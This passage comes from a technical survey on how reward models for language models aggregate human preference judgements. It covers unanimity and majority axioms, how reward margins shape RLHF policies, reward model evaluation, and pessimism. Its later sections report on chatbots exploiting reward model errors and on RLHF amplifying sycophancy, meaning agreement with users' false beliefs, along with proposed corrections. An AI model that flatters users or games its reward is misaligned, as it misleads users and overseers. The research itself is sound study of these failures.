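Ge and colleagues prove that with linear rewards, maximum likelihood can violate both axioms. Their theorem covers any penalty that is lower for some prediction than for a tie, provided the penalty is either strictly convex, or convex and never falls as a prediction gets more wrong. This includes the logistic penalty and most common alternatives.

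In this example, adapted from their construction, 70 percent of judges like long, accurate answers and value one percentage point of accuracy as much as 20 extra words. The other 30 percent simply prefer shorter answers. Every judge compares every pair of answers.

| Answer | Length | Accuracy | Rank for the 70 percent | Rank for the 30 percent | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 words | 90% | 1 | 4 | 1.00 |
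| B | 200 words | 90% | 2 | 3 | 0.71 |
| C | 100 words | 40% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 90 words | 41% | 3 | 1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but maximum likelihood ranks C above D. D ranks above C only if a percentage point of accuracy is worth more than 10 words, and in the fitted weights it is worth only about 3. The majority's ranking (A, B, D, C) is feasible because it is the larger group's own ranking, so the fit violates both the unanimity and the majority axioms.

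The judges split 70 to 30 on the other five pairs. To match that split exactly, each of those pairs would need a utility difference of 0.85, however different the two answers are. No weighted sum can give all five pairs that difference, so the fit is a compromise, with a difference of 0.29 between A and B and 1.00 between A and C. C and D are so similar that the fitted weights give them almost the same utility. Ranking them wrongly gives a loss of 0.704 per judge, and ranking them correctly by the same margin would give 0.683. Correcting the mistake would therefore reduce the loss only slightly, even though every judge disagrees with the learned ranking of C and D.

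The error count adds a full error for each of those judges. With seven judges in the first group and three in the second, the maximum likelihood ranking contradicts 25 of their 60 judgements, while A, B, D, C contradicts 15. Counting wrong predictions therefore gives the right ranking here.

The general proof starts with three options on which two groups disagree and adds a near copy of each. As a copy moves closer to its original, the comparison between them influences the fit less, but everyone can still agree on which is better. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the published proof contains an incorrect value, which can be corrected without affecting the theorem.

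Perfect agreement is rare among hundreds of judges, but Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a method that reverses a unanimous preference ignores the strongest consensus that data can contain. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, suggest a setting where unanimity is common. Some developers train models on comparisons made according to a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If each principle is treated as a voter, a method that reverses unanimous preferences can give the higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful than another.

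### What counting wrong predictions guarantees

Ge and colleagues call the feasible ranking with the fewest errors the linear Kemeny ranking. It always satisfies majority consistency. Any ranking must contradict at least the minority on each pair, and the majority's ranking contradicts only the minority. So if the majority's ranking is feasible, no other ranking can have as few errors.

Ge and colleagues also show, in an appendix, that the linear Kemeny rule can violate Pareto optimality. In their counterexample, six people rank 20 options with seven features. All six give the first feature more weight than the second. Five of the six give the second more weight than the third, five give the third more than the fourth, and so on, until five give the seventh more than the first. These seven inequalities form a loop, so any single set of weights the rule chooses must violate at least one of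 them.

The inequality that everyone accepts determines the order of only one pair of options, while each of the other six determines the order of three pairs. Even if all the inequalities in the loop could hold at once, there would be 18 errors, because each of those six has one dissenter, who disagrees about three pairs. Breaking the unanimous inequality adds 6 errors, for a total of 24. Breaking any other one replaces 3 errors with 15, for a total of 30. Minimizing errors therefore reverses the unanimous preference, and everyone's favourite option, which is in that pair, ends up in second place.

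The error count gives unanimity no special weight. If six people agree about one pair, that counts as six judgements, and the ranking with the fewest errors will contradict all six if doing so avoids contradicting a larger number elsewhere. This trade-off never arises when every ranking is feasible, and the ordinary Kemeny rule satisfies Pareto optimality.

That difference explains a conflict in the literature. A table in *Differential Voting* lists the linear Kemeny rule, the Bradley-Terry fit and majority-based rules as Pareto optimal, although it describes the Kemeny rule as restricted to feasible rankings. The caption attributes the table partly to "standard social-choice facts", which require every ranking to be available. Those facts also apply to the experiments An and colleagues ran, which gave each option its own score. But the table is wrong for linear rewards, as the 20-option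 counterexample shows. Instead of majority consistency, the table uses a condition that requires any option that beats every other by majority to come first. No linear method can always meet that condition, because three people's shared second choice can beat every other option by majority even when no linear reward ranks it first.

### A rule that satisfies both axioms

A simple remedy would be to take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers already do this. If the majority's ranking is feasible, the labels left after the vote never conflict, and maximum likelihood can fit them arbitrarily closely by increasing the weights. Ge and colleagues prove that voting first restores majority consistency.

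No linear method that uses only the winner of each majority vote can guarantee Pareto optimality. The proof uses five people and nine options, one of which beats all the others but can't be ranked first by any linear method. Some other option must therefore rank above it. For whichever option the method chooses, Ge and colleagues can construct preferences for five people that produce exactly the same majority results, but with all five preferring the majority winner to that option. This is possible because the majority result is the same whether an option loses three to two or five to nothing.

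The proposed rule uses both majority and unanimous preferences. An option's Copeland score is the number of other options it beats by majority. The rule fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the remaining option with the highest Copeland score that can feasibly take it. At every step, it allows only feasible rankings that respect all unanimous preferences. Such a ranking always exists, because each person's own ranking is feasible and respects every unanimous preference.

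In the example with four answers, A beats three others, B two, D one and C none. The ranking A, B, D, C is feasible, so the rule returns it. Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies both axioms. It also ranks an option first whenever most people do, and moving the winner up in somebody's ranking never makes it lose. The number of small linear programs needed to find the result grows with the square of the number of options, while minimising the error count is hard in general.

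One drawback of the rule is that it can return the same ranking for two groups of people separately but a different one when they are combined. This can't happen with the linear Kemeny rule, apart from ties. Another drawback is that the rule returns only an order, without the margins that affect how a language model trained on the reward behaves.

Real judges also make mistakes, which the model rules out. If 100 judges all prefer D to C but each of them presses the wrong button 1 percent of the time, the recorded choices will be unanimous only 37 percent of the time. A developer would have to decide how large a majority to treat as unanimous.

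### Richer rewards and more balanced comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that maximum likelihood can still violate Pareto optimality with more flexible reward classes. This holds for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, if the size of their parameters is suitably limited. For polynomials of degree k, their example uses k(k + 1) + 2 options, which is 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten. With that many options, only one polynomial fits the disputed comparisons best, and it ranks a pair of nearly identical options the wrong way round.

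Every fixed class of this kind therefore fails on some dataset. But for any given set of options, a flexible enough class can give each option its own utility, and maximum likelihood then respects unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failures extend to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots.

They explain the failures by a limit on how large the weights can grow. When people disagree, large weights increase the penalty because they produce confident predictions that some of the choices contradict. The fit therefore keeps the weights small and prioritizes the comparisons that reduce the total penalty most, which are those that are common or whose options are far apart.

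An explicit limit on the weights can have the same effect even with one consistent person. Suppose someone's utility is the second feature plus half the first. Option a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.01, 0.01), so the person ranks them a, c, b. If the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1, maximum likelihood puts almost all the weight on the first feature, because that best separates a from the other two, and so ranks c below b.

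If unbalanced comparisons cause the problem, balancing them might help. Hollender and Kraiczy consider an ideal dataset in which the feature differences all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. They prove that, for linear rewards, maximum likelihood on this dataset satisfies Pareto optimality, even for pairs that nobody compared, as long as at least two people's weights point in different directions.

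The proof uses symmetry. With such balanced data, the penalty from one person's choices depends only on the size of the fitted weights and the angle between them and that person's own weights. Suppose the fit contradicts a unanimous preference. One can then turn the fitted weights towards the option that everyone prefers, keeping their size fixed and reducing their angle with every person's weights. This lowers everyone's penalty, so the original weights can't have been the best fit.

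Aouad and colleagues' result for normally distributed feature differences supports the same conclusion. In that case, maximum likelihood recovers a weighted average of people's weights, so if every person's weights favour D over C, the average does too.

Developers can equalise the lengths by dividing each feature difference by its length before fitting. In the example with 13 choices, all the choices then count equally. The longer answer wins 7 of them, so maximum likelihood gives answer length a positive weight of log(7/6), or 0.15, which agrees with the error count. Balancing the directions is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more of them. Both steps are necessary, because Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can fail even with perfectly balanced directions if the lengths vary with direction.

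What counts as balanced also depends on the units. Directions that are evenly spread when length is measured in hundreds of words are no longer evenly spread when it is measured in single words. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether the features inside a language model have a natural scale that would determine which units to use. Even with ideal data, maximum likelihood can violate majority consistency.

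### What it costs to enforce the axioms

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the linear reward but add a separate bonus or deduction for each option, which they call slack. The reward of option c becomes

r(c) = θ·φ(c) + ε(c),

where φ(c) is its list of features and ε(c) its slack. They look for the smallest total slack, ignoring signs, with which every unanimous and majority preference holds by at least a margin η. If majorities form cycles, they drop some majority preferences but never a unanimous one.

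A solution always exists, because one could ignore the features and use slack alone to space the options η apart. For m options, this takes about ηm²/4 of total slack, and in the worst case every solution needs at least half that much. The total slack measures how far the reward departs from a linear one to satisfy the axioms.

However, each slack value applies only to a particular option, so a developer can use only the linear part to score a new answer. Minimizing slack doesn't always give the best linear part. In one of their examples, a single person ranks four options whose only feature has the values −1, −2, 60 and −3, in that order of preference. Minimizing slack requires a negative weight, which reverses four of the six pairs, while a positive weight would reverse only two. Maximum likelihood also gives a negative weight here, because the option at 60 is so far from the others that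 the two comparisons it loses outweigh the other four.

Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for every pair that the linear part ranks wrongly or by too small a margin. They tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. For each question, five people had ranked four statements. The test used 500 questions, 2,000 statements and 768 features, and scored only the linear part of each reward.

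| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Slack with the added charge | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The paper reports a 16.12 percent reduction in violations, but this figure is in percentage points, from 17.51 to 1.39 percent. The relative reduction is 92 percent. The first row also shows that maximum likelihood reverses some unanimous preferences in real data, not only in constructed examples.

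But the test favours the new methods because they directly target the pairs that the score counts, while maximum likelihood fits every judgement, including the minority's. The score is also computed on the same pairs used for fitting, so it doesn't show which method would rank new statements better.

### Whether the majority should decide

Pareto optimality is hard to dispute, because if everyone values D more than C, D has the higher average utility, however strongly each person feels. Majority consistency has no such justification. In the earlier example, an option helps 70 percent of people a little and hurts 30 percent a lot, so the majority's ranking favours it even though it lowers average utility. Halpern and colleagues note that comparisons leave out how strongly people hold their preferences, and a majority vote also discards how large the majority was.

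Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the axiom is desirable for another reason. With two groups, it requires the method to adopt the larger group's ranking completely. In the example with four answers, if the first group shrank from 51 to 49 percent, the required ranking would change from A, B, D, C to D, C, B, A. They suggest that a gradual compromise would be better in many applications.

Maximum likelihood does compromise, but the compromise doesn't reflect how strong people's preferences are either, because in this setting everyone always chooses the option they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly.

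## How each fit holds up when a system acts on the learned values

How much a system needs to know about people's values depends on how it will use that knowledge. Suppose a chatbot can give three answers to a question. One analyst estimates their rewards as 0, 1 and 2, and another as 0, 1 and 10. Both sets of rewards predict the same winner in every pair, so they make the same number of wrong predictions on any data.

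The table shows how a system would act on each set of rewards. In best-of-N sampling, the reference model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. RLHF, as before, weights each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(r/b), where r is the answer's reward and b sets the penalty for straying from the reference model. In the table, the reference model gives the three answers equally often and b is 1.

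| How the system acts | Rewards 0, 1, 2 | Rewards 0, 1, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the answer with the highest reward | Top answer 100% | Top answer 100% |
| Best of four samples | Top answer 80% | Top answer 80% |
| RLHF with b = 1 | Top answer 67% | Top answer over 99.9% |
| Chooses between the middle answer and an even gamble on the other two | Indifferent | Takes the gamble |

The first two rows depend only on the order of the rewards, but the last two also depend on how far apart the rewards are. The gamble could be advice that will turn out to be either excellent or useless. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, it is worth taking only when the chance of the top result is above 50 percent. A system that has learned rewards of 0, 1 and 10 would take it at any chance above 10 percent.

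### What rescaling can and cannot fix

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c changes exp(r/b) to exp(cr/b), which has the same effect as dividing the penalty b by c. Developers have to choose b anyway, so they don't need to know the unit of reward. For linear rewards, Aouad and colleagues point out that the direction of the weights determines all the policies RLHF can produce as b varies. Choices between gambles don't depend on the unit either. So if counting errors recovers the right direction, it gives a developer everything except the best value of b.

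A correct ranking of the answers does not determine the policy, which also depends on the margins between rewards. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and equal reference probabilities, the odds of the top answer over the middle one always equal the odds of the middle answer over the bottom one. With rewards of 0, 1 and 10, the first odds are the ninth power of the second. No value of b turns one policy into the other. In a rich reward class, the error count recovers only the order, so the trained chatbot's behaviour would depend on margins that the data had not determined.

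The rewards for different questions must also share a unit, because the same b applies to all of them. Linear weights guarantee this, but a separate ranking for each question doesn't.

Maximum likelihood measures reward in units of the noise in people's choices. As a result, if the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the reference model gives two answers equally often, a model trained with b = 1 chooses each one as often as the judges do. If the judges prefer one answer 60 percent of the time, the trained model chooses it 60 percent of the time at b = 1 and 98 percent of the time at b = 0.1. Strong optimisation therefore turns slight preferences into near certainties, whether or not the preferences are sound.

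### Whether accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy test, correlated with worse language models after RLHF. This suggested that choosing a reward model by its accuracy could mislead developers.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Training makes answers with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. If the answers that the language model usually gives have nearly equal rewards, training moves slowly, even if the rewards rank them perfectly. They measure the spread in rewards by the reward variance, which is the average squared difference between an answer's reward and the mean reward, over answers drawn from the language model.

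The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a proven lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward's variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. For a simplified language model with a separate parameter for each answer, a perfectly accurate reward can provably be arbitrarily slow to train on. A reward that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can be fast if it scores one good answer much higher than all the others.

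To test this, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges so that they could measure the true reward. They trained five reward models by maximum likelihood on different mixtures of comparisons. Some comparisons used answers from Pythia-2.8B, the language model they would later train, and others used answers from a public dataset. They built a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's rewards while keeping their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. Then they trained Pythia with each of the six and measured how much the true reward rose after one pass through the training questions.

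| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the rise in true reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on Pythia's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on the dataset's answers | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful, because they come from only six reward models and the artificial one has a large influence. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can change depending on which models are included. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on Pythia's own answers rose together, variance from 0.31 to 0.63 and accuracy from 59 to 66 percent. The combined measure did best, which suggests that a reward model needs both.

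The result also doesn't support the margins that maximum likelihood estimates, because wide margins can speed up training without being correct. The true reward had a variance of only 0.26, lower than that of any of the five trained models. For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model could still raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse, as the language model learned to exploit their errors.

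The best reward model also depends on the language model it trains. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65 to 91, on several language models, and no reward model was best for all of them. The lowest-scoring reward model had the highest reward variance every time and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in true reward.

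*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on a harder benchmark of 1,865 questions. Most questions have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 percent. The leading models on the original RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on the new one. Scores on the new benchmark correlated strongly with results in best-of-N sampling. They were also a helpful guide for reinforcement learning, but the highest scorer could still be a poor choice. Performance could fall considerably if the reward model and the language model came from different model families.

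Accuracy should matter more in best-of-N sampling than in reinforcement learning because best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the rewards. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. Developers therefore have a better reason to select reward models by counting errors if they plan to use that method.

### Likelihood and calibration as alternatives

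Likelihood on held-back comparisons also takes margins into account. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, so they choose the top answer over the middle one 73 percent of the time. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 have the same accuracy as the true rewards because they predict the same winner, but they give that winner a probability of almost 1. Their average penalty on that pair is therefore 2.42, compared with 0.58 for the true rewards.

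A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that answers given a 70 percent chance of winning do win 70 percent of the time. The rewards 0, 1 and 10 fail this test too. Malik and colleagues include a related check for questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be bigger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. Otherwise training may do more to make the chatbot prefer red to green than to make it avoid wrong answers.

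Good calibration doesn't ensure good behaviour, though. Suppose longer answers win 60 percent of comparisons, and a reward model always gives the longer answer a 60 percent chance of winning. It is perfectly calibrated, but a chatbot trained on it would learn only to write longer answers. A model that also used the answers' accuracy would score better on held-out likelihood. But this measure, like calibration, covers only the kinds of comparisons in the data, and a trained chatbot may give kinds of answers that nobody has compared.

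### When a good fit leads to a bad choice

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that this can happen even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the reward is linear. Their example has four options. In the version below, the options are answers, each either correct or wrong and either polite or plain. Being wrong lowers the true reward by 1, and being polite raises it by 0.1.

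Judges compare the two wrong answers thousands of times, but they compare the plain wrong answer with the plain correct one only once. The judge has a 27 percent chance of making a mistake in that comparison. The table shows what maximum likelihood learns if the judge picks the wrong answer.

| Answer | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and polite | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| Wrong and plain | −1.0 | 1.36 |
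| Correct and plain | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and polite | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The thousands of comparisons give an accurate weight for politeness, but the weight for being wrong depends entirely on one judge's choice and would grow without limit if the paper didn't cap the size of the weights. If that judge chooses wrongly, a system that picks the answer with the highest fitted reward gives the polite wrong answer, which is worse than the best answer by 1. As more comparisons of the two wrong answers are added, the average loss approaches 0.27, because the single comparison still goes wrong 27 percent of the time. The paper's proof guarantees an average loss above 0.1 for datasets of more than 500 comparisons.

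Yet in one sense the estimate converges. Write Δ for the difference between the fitted and true weights, and d(i) for the feature differences in comparison i. Zhu and colleagues measure the error by

√( (1/n) Σ (Δ·d(i))² ),

which is the typical error in the predicted utility difference for the pairs in the data. They show that it is at most of the order of √(q/n) for q features and n comparisons. In the example, the weight for being wrong is off by about 2.4, but it affects only one of the n comparisons, so its contribution disappears as n grows.

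Held-out likelihood doesn't reveal the problem either, for the same reason. With 10,000 comparisons, and held-out ones in the same proportions, the fitted reward's average penalty would be about 0.69, only about 0.0001 higher than the true reward's. Counting wrong predictions also puts the polite wrong answer first, because agreeing with the one judge who preferred it gives the fewest errors.

Zhu and colleagues simulated the example with 10 to 500 comparisons, 100 times for each size. The error of the maximum likelihood estimate fell as their theory predicts, but the resulting policy remained poor. They suggest that this kind of failure causes a pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed in 2022, in which the true reward first rises and then falls as a system optimises a learned reward.

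### Pessimism about answers with little data

Zhu and colleagues propose pessimism as a remedy. The system keeps every set of weights that is statistically compatible with the comparisons, scores each policy by the lowest value that any of those weights give it, and chooses the policy with the highest score. An answer that differs from the familiar ones in a poorly measured way has a wide range of possible values, so its lowest value is poor.

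Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the system has to measure these values against a baseline, which in the example can be the plain correct answer. The system rejects the polite wrong answer because its value depends on the weight for being wrong, which could plausibly be well below zero. The polite correct answer differs from the baseline only in politeness, so with enough data its lowest plausible value is close to 0.1, and the system chooses it. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the pessimistic policy's loss that shrinks as 1/√n here, so a hundred times the data reduces the bound tenfold.

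The result of pessimism depends heavily on the baseline. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend using the features that appear most often in the data. In this example, those belong to the plain wrong answer, which is in every comparison. The correct answers differ from that baseline in a way the data measure poorly, so pessimism rules them out and again leads to the polite wrong answer. Avoiding unfamiliar answers helps only when the familiar ones are good. The general guarantee doesn't prevent this failure, since it is useful only if the data measure well how the best policy differs from the baseline.

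Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network. They argue that the usual RLHF penalty for straying from the reference model serves a similar purpose. How well it works depends on what the reference model already does. With the fitted rewards in the table and b = 1, a reference model that gives wrong answers 5 percent of the time would give them 17 percent of the time after training. One that gives them half the time would end up at 80 percent. (Both figures assume that it is polite half the time.)

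Collecting better data is a more direct solution. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking people to compare the pair of answers whose feature difference the existing data covers least well. In the example, that means comparing correct answers with wrong ones. With 100 such comparisons, judges would favour the wrong answer at least half the time in fewer than one dataset in 100,000, so both maximum likelihood and the error count would almost always learn that correct answers are better.

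### How optimisation amplifies bias in the labels

More comparisons don't help when judges systematically make the same mistake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies what happens during training when judges tend to reward sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's false belief. The reward model learns to reward it too, and training can then make the chatbot agree more than the reference model did.

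Suppose judges prefer, 60 percent of the time, an answer that agrees with a false belief to one that corrects it. Maximum likelihood gives agreement a reward advantage of 0.41. If the reference model agrees 20 percent of the time, the same advantage leads the trained model to agree 27 percent of the time at b = 1, 56 percent at b = 0.25 and 94 percent at b = 0.1.

In practice, some agreeing answers have higher rewards than others. Let p be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with the false belief. Let m1 be the average of exp(r/b) over agreeing answers, and m0 the average over correcting ones. The change in the share of agreeing answers is

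p(1 − p)(m1 − m0) / (p m1 + (1 − p) m0).

Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when m1 is greater than m0. If the reference model almost always corrects the belief or almost always agrees with it, sycophancy barely changes unless the ratio of m1 to m0 is extreme.

Because of the exponential, a few answers with very high rewards can determine the result. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0, and the rest, which are especially charming, have a reward of 4. Agreeing answers then average only 0.4, less than corrections. With weak optimisation (b = 10), agreement falls slightly, from 20 to 19 percent. Stronger optimisation raises it to 37 percent at b = 1 and 91 percent at b = 0.5. A developer who checked only the average rewards, or only a lightly trained model, would expect training to reduce sycophancy.

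The same problem can occur when the system ignores the margins, as in best-of-N sampling. With the same rewards, the system agrees with the false belief 8 percent of the time when it picks from 4 answers and 87 percent of the time when it picks from 100. Among 100 answers, there is usually at least one of the charming ones, and it wins because it ranks highest, regardless of the margin.

Maximum likelihood and the error count respond differently to a bias that is too weak to change the majority. Suppose judges would pick the agreeing answer 10 percent of the time if they were careful, but actually pick it 40 percent of the time. Both methods still rank the correction higher, but under maximum likelihood its advantage shrinks from 2.20 to 0.41. Training at b = 1 would then reduce agreement from 20 percent to 14 percent, whereas with careful judges it would fall to 3 percent. Once the bias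 changes the majority, both methods favour agreement.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. In best-of-N sampling, sycophancy rose with N on those questions and fell on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

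The experiment supports the link between reward and behaviour better than the link between judges and reward. The researchers measured the scores of finished reward models, not the errors of the people who labelled the data. For evidence about judges, they cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, since that person may share the mistake.

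They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above the reference model's level is

λ = b log(m1/m0),

or zero if m1 is already the smaller of the two. In the example with a 60 percent majority, λ is 0.41, exactly the advantage that the judges' bias created. Among all policies that don't increase agreement with the false belief, the corrected one is closest to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced.

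Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with this penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement. The developer also has to know which of the users' beliefs are false, and the comparisons alone don't show that.
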